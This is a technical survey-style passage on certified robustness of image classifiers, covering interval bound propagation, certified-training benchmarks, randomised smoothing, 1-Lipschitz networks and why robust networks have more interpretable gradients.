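Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs, certified training has to find one that is also easy to certify, so it loses much more accuracy than adversarial training does. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained the same seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different methods. Clean accuracy was 91.3% with ordinary training and 88.7% with adversarial training at a maximum-norm radius of 2/255. At that radius, the certified training method with the highest certified accuracy (64.4%) had a clean accuracy of only 78.8%. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 78.7% with adversarial training and 54.3% with the corresponding certified method.

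The adversarially trained network withstood attack on 72.4% of the test images at 2/255, but a leading verifier, allowed 1,000 seconds per image, could not certify any of the first ten. The verifier missed little on the certified network, where attacks failed on 67.7% of the test images, only 3.3 points more than the verifier certified. Most of the accuracy loss therefore occurs during training, where the leading methods for the maximum norm all use IBP.

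### How IBP loses precision

IBP describes a box by its centre and by a radius for each coordinate. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, set out the steps:

1. Start with the input x as the centre and ε as every radius.
2. At a linear layer with weight matrix W and offset b, a box with centre c and radii r becomes a box with centre Wc + b and radii |W|r. Here |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value.
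3. At a ReLU layer, apply the ReLU to the lower and upper ends of each interval separately.
4. At the output, bound each rival's score minus the correct class's score. If every upper bound is below zero, the prediction has a certificate.

Certified training with IBP puts these upper bounds into the usual loss in place of the actual score differences.

A network with two linear layers shows how IBP loses precision. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second adds the results, so x₂ cancels and the output is 2x₁. If each input can move by up to ε, the output can move by up to 2ε. IBP gives each hidden value a radius of 2ε and adds the two radii, which makes 4ε. The output could move that far only if x₂ were at the top of its range in one hidden value and at the bottom in the other, but x₂ has the same value in both.

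Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true radius divided by the IBP radius, which is one half here. If the output is the correct class's lead and equals 1, the prediction is safe for every ε below 0.5, but IBP can prove this only for ε below 0.25.

In a linear network, the true radii are |W₂W₁|ε. The matrices are multiplied before absolute values are taken, so terms of opposite sign cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation and gives radii of |W₂||W₁|ε. In an untrained network the signs are random, so the terms in a sum over d hidden units mostly cancel and the true radius grows like √d, while the IBP radius grows like d. Tightness, the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius, therefore shrinks like 1/√d. It is about 0.056 for 500 hidden units and falls exponentially as layers are added.

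### What exact boxes demand of the weights

IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all nonzero contributions through the hidden units have the same sign. The example fails this condition because x₂ contributes +1 through the first hidden unit and −1 through the second.

If no weight is zero, the condition fixes most of the signs in the overall matrix W₂W₁. With d inputs and d outputs, one can choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs freely, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Any two outputs must then respond in the same direction to every input, or in opposite directions to every input. For example, if fur raises the scores for both "cat" and "dog", pointed ears cannot raise the "cat" score and lower the "dog" score. A ReLU network has more freedom because different units are active for different images, but the same pressure applies around each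 image.

IBP training pushes networks a long way towards this condition. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that tightness rose with the training radius until it reached 0.98, while adversarial training hardly changed it. They also compared five training methods on a four-layer network:

| Training method | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean | Certified | Tightness, 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
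|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

COLT trains with a tighter relaxation instead of IBP. IBP-R adds a weak IBP penalty to adversarial training, and SABR applies IBP only to a small box around an adversarial example. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so differences in tuning may explain part of the pattern.

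At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. Certified accuracy is highest at low tightness for 2/255 and at high tightness for 8/255. A likely reason for the difference is that these researchers certify the finished network with a much stronger verifier than IBP. When the box is small, that verifier can certify a network even if IBP is imprecise on it. A larger box leaves more units undecided and more cases to split, so the verifier depends more on the network being easy to bound.

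### Why the looser bound trains better

Training with IBP has mostly worked better than training with tighter relaxations, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true worst case. Both papers by Mao and colleagues cite work that attributes this to harder optimisation. A slight change in the weights can make a tighter bound jump or change sharply, which makes it difficult to minimise by gradient descent.

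One common relaxation, for instance, bounds a ReLU from below by a line of slope 0 or 1, whichever fits the unit's input range better. For a unit whose input lies between −1 and 0.99, the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 0. If the upper end moves to 1.01, the slope switches to 1 and the lower bound drops to −1. The IBP interval for the same unit changes only from [0, 0.99] to [0, 1.01].

IBP is also loose mainly on networks not trained with it. Training with IBP reduces the bound partly by changing the network so that the bound is tight, so the initial looseness matters less than it seems to. Making the bound tight restricts the weights, which lowers the network's accuracy.

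Extra width eases the restriction somewhat. Doubling the width of the standard seven-layer network raised IBP-R's clean accuracy at 2/255 from 78.4% to 80.5% and its certified accuracy from 60.9% to 62.0%. Mao and colleagues say that width improved certified accuracy in every setting, although in their results plain IBP's fell slightly at 8/255, from 34.17% to 33.98%. Extra depth was less useful, and beyond seven layers even the share of training images that IBP could certify fell.

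### Moving along the trade-off

Newer methods recover accuracy by using less IBP. SABR sets the size of its box as a fraction of the full one, where 1 gives IBP and 0 gives adversarial training. At 2/255, shrinking the box to 40% of full size improved both clean and certified accuracy, but shrinking it further reduced certified accuracy. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial and IBP losses, and changing the weight has a similar effect. Neither method's loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still valid because the verifier computes them after training.

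In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues gave each method the same training schedule and verifier and tuned it systematically. These are their results for the maximum norm:

| Dataset and radius | Ordinary training: clean | IBP: clean / certified | Highest certified accuracy: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 98.87% / 98.26% | 99.16% / 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.54% / 93.80% | 98.56% / 93.95% |
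| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 78.82% / 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

When all methods were treated equally, the newer ones lost much of their published lead at large radii. On MNIST at radius 0.3, their lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 0.52 points to 0.15. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the lead is 0.13 points, although their clean accuracy is almost six points higher than IBP's.

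The CTBENCH comparison of tightness agrees with the earlier one. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, methods with higher tightness had steadily lower certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the larger radii, networks of similar tightness differed a good deal in certified accuracy, and the least tight network was not necessarily the best. Lowering tightness therefore reliably improves certified accuracy only at small radii.

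#### Why single results mislead

A published result is usually one point on a trade-off curve between clean and certified accuracy. The original SABR paper reported 79.2% clean and 62.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while CTBENCH reports 77.9% and 63.6% for the same method. These figures are not enough to tell whether the second result is an improvement or a different point on the same curve.

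Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare the curves instead. For each method, they ran an automatic search over settings such as the learning rate, the training radius and the weight on the clean loss, with 300 trials per benchmark. They kept the Pareto front, the settings for which no other setting improved one accuracy without lowering the other.

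The search found better settings than the published ones in nearly all cases. At radius 2/255, SABR gained more than one point in both clean and certified accuracy over earlier results. CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that combines IBP with a tighter bound, gained nearly six points in clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points in both clean and certified accuracy. At radius 8/255, the methods were close together, and plain IBP was among the best for anyone who prefers high clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, and that researchers had underrated the older methods because they tuned them poorly.

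They also checked the effect of tuning on the test images, a habit that affects most figures in this field, including those in CTBENCH and their own main results. When they repeated the search for CIFAR-10 with a validation set taken from the training images, every resulting front was strictly worse. The published accuracies are therefore probably too high as estimates for new images, though it is less clear by how much. The validation set took 20% of the training images, and if the final networks trained only on the rest, some of the drop comes from having less data.

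### Noise, offset and temperature

For the Euclidean norm, the main control in randomised smoothing is the noise level σ. For a given vote, the certified radius grows in proportion to σ, but more noise often lowers the vote, which can outweigh the gain. With two classes, σ = 0.25 and a winning vote of 99%, the radius is 0.58. If doubling the noise lowers the vote to 85%, the radius falls to 0.52. Noise also blurs away small regions of a class, so the clean accuracy of the majority vote tends to fall.

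Researchers normally train the base classifier on noisy images to limit this loss. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that this does not always help. If a class's regions are far apart, training on noise shrinks each region and the vote shrinks it again, so the clean error gets worse. If the regions are close together, noisy training reduces the error for some distributions. Their experiments suggest that MNIST and CIFAR-10 fall into the second case. They also got better results by choosing the training noise and the voting noise separately instead of making them equal, as is usual.

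In a 1-Lipschitz network, the loss function does the same job. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, subtract an offset from the correct class's score before computing the loss, which trains the network to score that class above every other by a clear margin. The certified radius here is that margin divided by √2, so their usual offset of 0.25 corresponds to a target radius of about 0.18, and an offset of √2 to a radius of 1.

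The temperature has the same role as in Béthune and colleagues' loss, but Prach and Lampert divide the scores by it, so a low value here corresponds to a high one there. The offset also affects how strongly training enlarges a lead, because it changes the slope of the loss. With two classes, a temperature of 0.25 and an image already classified correctly with a lead of 0.5, the slope is 27% of its maximum for an offset of 0.25 and 97% for an offset of √2.

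Prach and Lampert show how much accuracy depends on the loss by training the same 1-Lipschitz architecture with two settings of the loss function. The function divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. With t = 0, multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't encourage the large gaps between scores that certificates require. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). With t = 0.1, it reached 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy. The architectural constraint was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the 16-point difference in clean accuracy.

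### How well certificates carry over to new data

Certified accuracy drops much more between training and test images than clean accuracy does. Prach and Lampert report that an ordinary network classified 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 94% of the test images correctly. Their 1-Lipschitz network certified 93% of the training images at radius 36/255, but only 62% of the test images.

To test how much additional data would help, they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes through the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set raised certified test accuracy by about five points. Longer training on the same images helped much less. If the trend continued, raising accuracy from 62% to 90% would take between five and six doublings, or about 2.4 million images, but it would probably take more because the curve for MNIST flattened at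 high accuracies. A fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, which suggests that the built-in assumptions about images that help so much in ordinary training are of little use here.

#### When data cannot reveal the robust rule

The same paper proves that there can be too little data to learn a robust classifier even when a perfect one exists. Its artificial task has 23 features. Of these, 22 are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign is the label. A classifier that uses only this last feature is always right until an attacker sets the feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to use the rule. There are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them. No learning method can then exceed 50.6% robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules.

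CIFAR-10 partly resembles this task but is less extreme. Prach and Lampert split its images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. The last 2,560 of the 3,072 components hold only 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on these alone reached 85% test accuracy, while a 1-Lipschitz network certified only 9% of images. Trained on the other 512, the 1-Lipschitz network still certified 61%, almost as many as with the full images. Much of what an ordinary network can use is therefore too faint for a certified one. An ordinary network generalises poorly from the strongest components alone. When trained on the first 16, it fitted at least 99% of the training images but got only 43% of the test images right.

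Some images also seem hard for every certified network. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues found 452 MNIST test images out of 10,000 that none of six networks certified at radius 0.3. If the networks had failed independently, they would have had almost no failures in common.

Certified training can also affect accuracy on data from a different source. The CTBENCH networks trained on MNIST did better than an ordinary network on most kinds of corrupted digits, relative to their clean accuracy, but failed when the brightness changed. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not tend to do better on the corrupted digits, so the benefit appears to come from something other than the certificates.

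### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting usually means that, late in training, robust accuracy falls on new data while it keeps rising on the training data. The equivalent problem is much milder in ordinary networks, which can often fit their training data perfectly without losing clean accuracy on new data.

For CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert ruled out the possibility that the gap in their figures came from networks too small to be robust. They trained with an offset of √2 for 3,000 passes, without the usual random cropping and flipping. Their fully connected network then had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at radius 1, but far lower certified accuracy on the test images. The training images are again too sparse to determine how the network behaves around other images. From the distances between CIFAR-10 images, they estimate that a typical test image would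 need over 10³¹ training images to have one within a distance of about 1.

*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) proposes a loss to counter robust overfitting. Adversarial training gives every altered training image the same weight. The "holistic robust" loss also shifts weight towards the images with the highest losses, because a finite sample may contain too few hard cases. It limits how far the reweighted data may differ from the original sample. For example, if nine images have a worst-case loss of 0.1 and a tenth has 2.1, the average is 0.3. Raising the tenth image's weight from 10% to 20% increases the average to 0.5. Another part of the loss protects against tampered training data.

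With a suitable limit, this loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the average worst-case loss on new data. Because this bounds an average, it does not certify any particular prediction. If an attack supplies the altered images, the bound also depends on the attack finding the worst ones.

### Larger networks and generated images

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) tested how much larger networks and extra data help when combined. Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks needed a lot of computation to keep their weight matrices orthogonal. LipNeXt uses an update that keeps the matrices very nearly orthogonal throughout training, and it replaces convolutions with one-position shifts of the image, which also preserve length. These changes made networks of up to two billion parameters practical.

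These are the results for CIFAR-10 with Euclidean radii:

| Parameters | Training images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | CIFAR-10 only | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | CIFAR-10 only | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | With generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | With generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

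These figures are not comparable with the maximum-norm results. An attacker who spreads a Euclidean change of 36/255 evenly over all 3,072 values can alter each by only about 0.65/255, much less than the 2/255 limit in the maximum-norm results.

Without extra data, quadrupling the network's size raised clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the smallest radius, but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues report that in still larger networks clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell, which they attribute to robust overfitting. The larger network may also have traded larger leads over the runner-up class for more correct predictions. Certified accuracy on the training images would help distinguish these explanations, but their tables cover only test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same increase in size improved certified accuracy at all three radii.

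Adding images generated by a diffusion model to the training data raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy by 6.0 points at the smallest radius and 11.6 at the largest, which supports the overfitting explanation. Data also seems to have mattered more than network size. With generated images, BRONet, an earlier 68-million-parameter network, rose from 70.6% to 78.3% at radius 36/255, and the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt is only 3.4 points above that.

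The largest of these networks reaches 92.7% clean accuracy, about a point below the 94% of Prach and Lampert's ordinary network. However, its accuracy depends on more data than the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Prach and Lampert note that the generated images had already been filtered using a model trained on 940 million images.

On ImageNet, training for certificates still greatly reduces accuracy. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, trained without generated images, reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. BRONet had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy with 86 million parameters, using generated images in training. A second LipNeXt of the same size, trained for radius 1, reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier, much smaller network.

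Randomised smoothing is still ahead on ImageNet at the smaller radius, where Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56.1%, about 15 points higher than LipNeXt. But LipNeXt runs the network once per image instead of 2,000 times, and its certificates hold with certainty, apart from rounding errors.

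## Why are the gradients of robust networks easier to read?

Robust training usually lowers accuracy, but it also tends to make a network's gradients easier to read, a benefit that Tsipras and colleagues did not expect. An ordinary network's saliency map, its input gradient drawn as an image, tends to look like random noise, while that of an adversarially trained network often traces the object. The several explanations for this fit together fairly well, but most of the evidence comes from networks whose robustness is empirical rather than certified. In certified networks, something other than the certificate seems to make the gradients readable.

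### The linear case

In a linear classifier, robustness at an input and resemblance between the input and the gradient are the same quantity, as Etmann, Lunz and colleagues showed in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019). Such a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Its gradient is the list of weights, w, at every input. The alignment of an input x is the length of its projection onto the gradient direction:

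alignment = |x · w| / ‖w‖,

where x · w is the sum of the products of matching entries. The decision boundary runs through the origin at right angles to w, so this length is also the distance from x to the boundary.

For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. With weights (1, 0), the alignment is 3, and the boundary is the vertical axis, which is also 3 away from the input. With weights (0.6, 0.8), the alignment is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and the boundary is 5 away. These weights are the input scaled down to length 1, and no other direction puts the boundary further from the input.

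A gradient that looks like static scores poorly on this measure. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and its projection onto a random direction is typically about 1/388 of its length, so the boundary of a linear classifier with random weights would be very close to the photograph.

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so that gradient cannot resemble many different images at once. A network's gradient can change from image to image, but then the equality no longer holds exactly.

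### Where nonlinearity breaks the equality

Adding a constant term to the classifier can make the distance to the boundary differ from the alignment. For example, if the classifier with weights (1, 0) adds 2 to its total, the boundary moves to a distance of 5 from the input (3, 4), while the alignment stays at 3.

Networks contain many such constants, called biases. Their saliency maps also show the gradient of the top score alone, whereas the boundary depends on the top score's lead over its closest rival. For ReLU networks, Etmann and colleagues prove that

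distance ≤ alignment + ‖x‖ × D + |β| / ‖g‖.

Here g is the gradient of the lead, β is the part of the lead that comes from the biases, and D measures how much the direction of g differs from that of the saliency map. The distance is estimated by treating the network as linear around x. A distant boundary forces the alignment to be high if the last two terms are small, but the bound allows almost any alignment if they are large.

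Etmann and colleagues varied robustness by penalising large gradients of the loss with different strengths, in 16 small networks for MNIST and a series of 50-layer ResNets for ImageNet. They estimated the distance to the boundary by attacking 1,000 images per network. On both datasets the median alignment rose with the median distance, although on MNIST it eventually levelled off. Across individual images, distance and alignment were closely correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet, so the linear account does not predict which photographs will have readable maps.

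The ImageNet result is also odd because the product of the image and the gradient direction was negative about as often as it was positive, so its median was close to zero. Rising alignment there means that the product spread out in both directions, without the gradient coming to point consistently along the image.

Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how linear the networks were. On ImageNet, the linear part's share of the lead rose from about 40% to almost 100% as the penalty grew, so the networks became more like the simple example. (Their text gives these figures for MNIST, but the plot's caption shows they belong to ImageNet.) On MNIST, the linear part made up most of the lead at first, then fell below half at about the distance where the alignment levelled off.

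Alignment is also an imperfect measure of readability. Black pixels in MNIST have the value zero, so the gradient at those pixels adds nothing to the projection. Adding a constant to every pixel, and adjusting the network to compensate, changes the alignment but not the saliency map.

### Robustness off the image manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer another explanation, which relates the gradient to the whole set of plausible images instead of to a single one. They assume that these images lie on a manifold, a thin surface within the space of all pixel combinations. Moving along the manifold produces another plausible image, for instance one with a slightly longer ear, while moving off it adds something like static. A gradient that lies along the manifold should therefore look like a meaningful change to the object.

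Their theorem connects this with robustness. Add a little Gaussian noise to an image, and split the noise into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it. Call the network off-manifold robust, with ratio ρ, if the off-manifold part alone causes at most a share ρ of the average squared change in the score that the whole noise causes. In the limit of vanishing noise, this holds exactly when at most a share ρ of the gradient's squared length lies off the manifold. The proof is short:

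1. For tiny noise u, the score changes by the product of the gradient and u.
2. The average square of that change is σ² times the squared length of the gradient, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
3. With only the off-manifold part of the noise, the average is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part.
4. Dividing one by the other cancels σ².

If the manifold is a horizontal line and the gradient is (3, 1), the ratio is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. With larger noise, the curvature of the manifold makes the equality only approximate.

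#### The best possible classifier

The theorem does not explain why a network should be robust in this lopsided way. Srinivas and colleagues point to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which reports the true probability of each class. With two classes, the gradient of its log odds for "cat" over "dog" is

∇ log p(x | cat) − ∇ log p(x | dog),

where p(x | cat) is how common the image x is among cat pictures. If cats and dogs appear against the same backgrounds, changing the background affects both terms equally and the effects cancel. Only the animal is left in the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues call the animal the signal and the background the distractor, and they state as a theorem that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the manifold of the signal.

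Their definition of a distractor is slightly too weak for the cancellation, because it requires only that the background on its own carry no information about the class. Suppose an animal is a cat exactly when its colour matches the background. Neither colour alone is informative, but the best classifier needs both. The cancellation works if the background adds no information about the class once the animal's appearance is known. The theorem also has little bearing on tasks without a distractor, such as plain MNIST or a large set of varied classes in which the background helps to identify the object.

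Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that robust training removes the off-manifold part of the gradient first, even though it treats all directions alike. Their argument is easiest to see for a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. The training images lie on the manifold, so shrinking the off-manifold part does not make the network fit them any worse. Shrinking the on-manifold part does, because the network needs it to tell the classes apart. Srinivas and colleagues test this hypothesis by experiment.

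#### Three regimes

For these tests, Srinivas and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, smoothing and adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images.

They also needed to measure how readable a gradient is. Nobody has a Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs for comparison, so they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. To estimate the direction in which images become more common, they subtracted a noisy image from its cleaned-up version and divided the difference by the variance of the noise. They compared this direction with the network's gradient using LPIPS, a similarity measure that compares the activations two images produce in AlexNet and agrees well with human judgement.

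As they strengthened the robust training, the networks passed through three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher than on it, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than on it | Roughly constant | High | Reaches its peak |
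| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Drops steeply | Declines |

More robustness therefore improves the gradients only up to a point, beyond which it harms both readability and accuracy. The different training methods showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, and the decline also appeared on a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images. On full-size ImageNet, where Srinivas and colleagues used existing adversarially trained networks, similarity rose throughout the range they tested.

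Pang and colleagues give a separate reason to expect a peak. They show that, for adversarial training with a small radius ε, their self-consistent robust error (SCORE) is approximately the ordinary error plus 2ε times the average mismatch between the gradient of the true class probability and the gradient of the network's. Lowering SCORE therefore tends to make the network's gradient more like the true one. But SCORE starts to rise again once training pushes the standard robust error too low, and then either the ordinary error or the mismatch must grow.

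Srinivas and colleagues also tested networks on MNIST images with the letter "A" added as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive still.

Srinivas and colleagues measured the effect of fixed-size perturbations on and off the manifold, which is a weaker test than the theorem requires. There are far more directions off the manifold than on it, so a gradient can have only a small component in a typical off-manifold direction and still have most of its length off the manifold. For example, if the manifold has 100 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, equally long perturbations on and off it have equal effects when 97% of the gradient's squared length lies off the manifold. The rise and fall in similarity is stronger evidence because it does not depend on this measurement.

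### Networks smoothed with noise

In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) looked at gradients under randomised smoothing, which provides certificates. They took a 50-layer ResNet trained on noisy ImageNet photographs and averaged its outputs over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. They then altered a photograph over 300 steps, following the gradient of the averaged score for another class. The results resembled the new class, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produced something closer to noise. They judged the images by eye, without a numerical measure.

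These images lie far outside any certificate. Kaur and colleagues allowed a Euclidean change of 40, or about a tenth of the brightness range for each colour value. At this noise level, Cohen and colleagues' procedure with 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most about 1.9. Kaur and colleagues also generated the images using the network's averaged scores, while the usual certificate applies to the majority vote.

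With a noise standard deviation of 1, the procedure tended to produce a single coherent object, while with 0.25 it scattered fragments of the object over the image. Kaur and colleagues also repeated the procedure, without changing the noise level, on a base network trained by SmoothAdv, which applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier and gives much higher certified accuracy. They saw no large difference in image quality.

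#### What training on noise does to the gradient

A theorem by Pang and colleagues describes how noise in the training data affects gradients. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the network gives to the label y, and let v be the variance of the noise. For small v,

loss with noise ≈ loss without noise + (v/2) × average of ∇ log q(y | x) · ∇ log p(x | y).

Training lowers the loss, so it tends to make the product negative. This pushes the network's gradient towards the direction in which images of the class become rarer. Pang and colleagues take this alignment as evidence that robust training has something in common with learning to generate images, but the similarity that Srinivas and colleagues measured would lead one to expect the opposite sign.

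The sign is easier to understand if we work out the average for an accurate network. By Bayes' rule, ∇ log p(x | y) is the sum of ∇ log p(y | x) and ∇ log p(x). If the network's probabilities are the true ones, the contribution of ∇ log p(x) averages to zero over the labels. This leaves the average squared length of the network's own gradient, which cannot be negative, so for such a network the noise term penalises long gradients. Srinivas and colleagues also note that training on unlimited noisy copies is equivalent to penalising the gradient. The theorem therefore supports their argument that a penalty removes the off-manifold part of the gradient first, more than it supports a direct match with the class density.

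However, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is not small. Over 150,528 colour values, it has a length of about 194, nearly five times the change that Kaur and colleagues allowed. The theorem also covers only the training loss, not the vote or the certificate. Pang and colleagues do not consider their explanation conclusive.

### 1-Lipschitz networks and optimal transport

For one kind of certified network, a theorem gives the exact direction of the gradient. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) studies networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a loss that comes from optimal transport. Optimal transport pairs the members of two groups to minimise the total distance within the pairs. For two classes, the loss rewards a large difference between the classes' average scores and penalises images whose score does not reach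 a chosen margin on the correct side of zero.

They prove that, for the function that minimises this loss, the gradient at an image lies along the line to its partner in the other class. Suppose a cat and its partner, a dog, are 5 apart. The minimising function separates their scores as far as the Lipschitz limit allows, so the score might fall from 2 at the cat to −3 at the dog. To fall by 5 over a distance of 5, the score must fall at the maximum rate, 1 per unit of distance, all along the line between them. The gradient at the cat therefore has length 1 and lies along this line.

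If the classes are separate and the margin is small enough, the nearest point on the decision boundary lies on the same line, at a distance equal to the score, here 2, so the Lipschitz certificate is exact. The smallest successful attack also moves the image towards a real member of the other class. Serrurier and colleagues interpret this attack as a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to change for the network to classify the image as a dog.

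This holds for the ideal function, which training only approximates. The pairing also uses distances between pixels, so the partner may be a dog in a similar position against a similar background, and the gradient would show only the differences between the two pictures. Serrurier and colleagues report that following the gradient produced clear changes in images of clothing and faces but less convincing changes on ImageNet, perhaps because it is hard to define a transport plan for every pair of its 1,000 classes.

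#### Explanation metrics

They compared the saliency maps of these networks with those of ordinary networks of similar size. Fidelity is the correlation between the total importance a map gives to a group of pixels and the drop in score when random noise replaces them. Instability is 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby inputs, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz | Fidelity, ordinary | Instability, 1-Lipschitz | Instability, ordinary |
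|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks did better on every dataset, though only very slightly in fidelity on cats and dogs. Their maps were still far from stable, since an instability of 0.60 means a rank correlation of only 0.40 between the maps of nearby inputs. A gradient can still change direction quickly when its length is limited.

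The advantage also depends on the explanation method. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarser map from an internal layer, had higher fidelity on the ordinary ImageNet network (0.046) than on the 1-Lipschitz one (0.029).

#### Comparison with human attention

Serrurier and colleagues also used ClickMe, a collection of maps in which people marked the parts of about 200,000 ImageNet photographs that matter for recognising the object. They computed the rank correlation between each saliency map and the human map, then divided it by the agreement among people. The 1-Lipschitz networks scored higher than all the other networks compared, of which there were more than 100, including a ResNet trained specifically to match human maps.

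The 1-Lipschitz ResNet classified 67% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75% for the ordinary version. Doubling the number of parameters raised this to 70% and also improved the agreement with people. Training took three to six times as long.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constraint. The ordinary networks used cross-entropy loss, ReLU units and batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. The 1-Lipschitz networks used the transport loss, near-orthogonal layers and GroupSort units, which sort pairs of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. Any of these differences could have changed the gradients.

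### Gradients at right angles to the boundary

The transport theorem is a special case of a more general idea, that a gradient is informative when it points straight at the decision boundary. A linear classifier's gradient always does. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions, each with its own gradient. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, explain that this gradient may be at right angles to a boundary that would exist if the region continued further, even though the network changes direction before reaching it. The saliency map then describes a boundary that isn't there. ("Normal" in the title means at right angles.)

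They bound the error using how fast the gradient changes. If it changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradient at an image differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance between them. With λ = 0.5 and a boundary 0.4 away, the difference is at most 0.2. Since the bound grows with the distance, moving the boundary further away does not tighten it unless the gradient also changes more slowly, which a certificate does not guarantee.

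Wang and colleagues prove that for single-layer smoothed networks, the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The theorem does not cover deeper networks.

Their experiments used adversarially trained networks without certificates. On ImageNet, the average distance between the gradient at an image and the gradient at the nearest adversarial example they could find was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for one trained at Euclidean radius 3. The gradients cannot have been scaled to length 1, because two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. Robust networks usually have shorter gradients, and shrinking both gradients twentyfold would shrink the distance between them twentyfold without changing the angle between them. Some of the improvement may therefore come only from the gradients being shorter.

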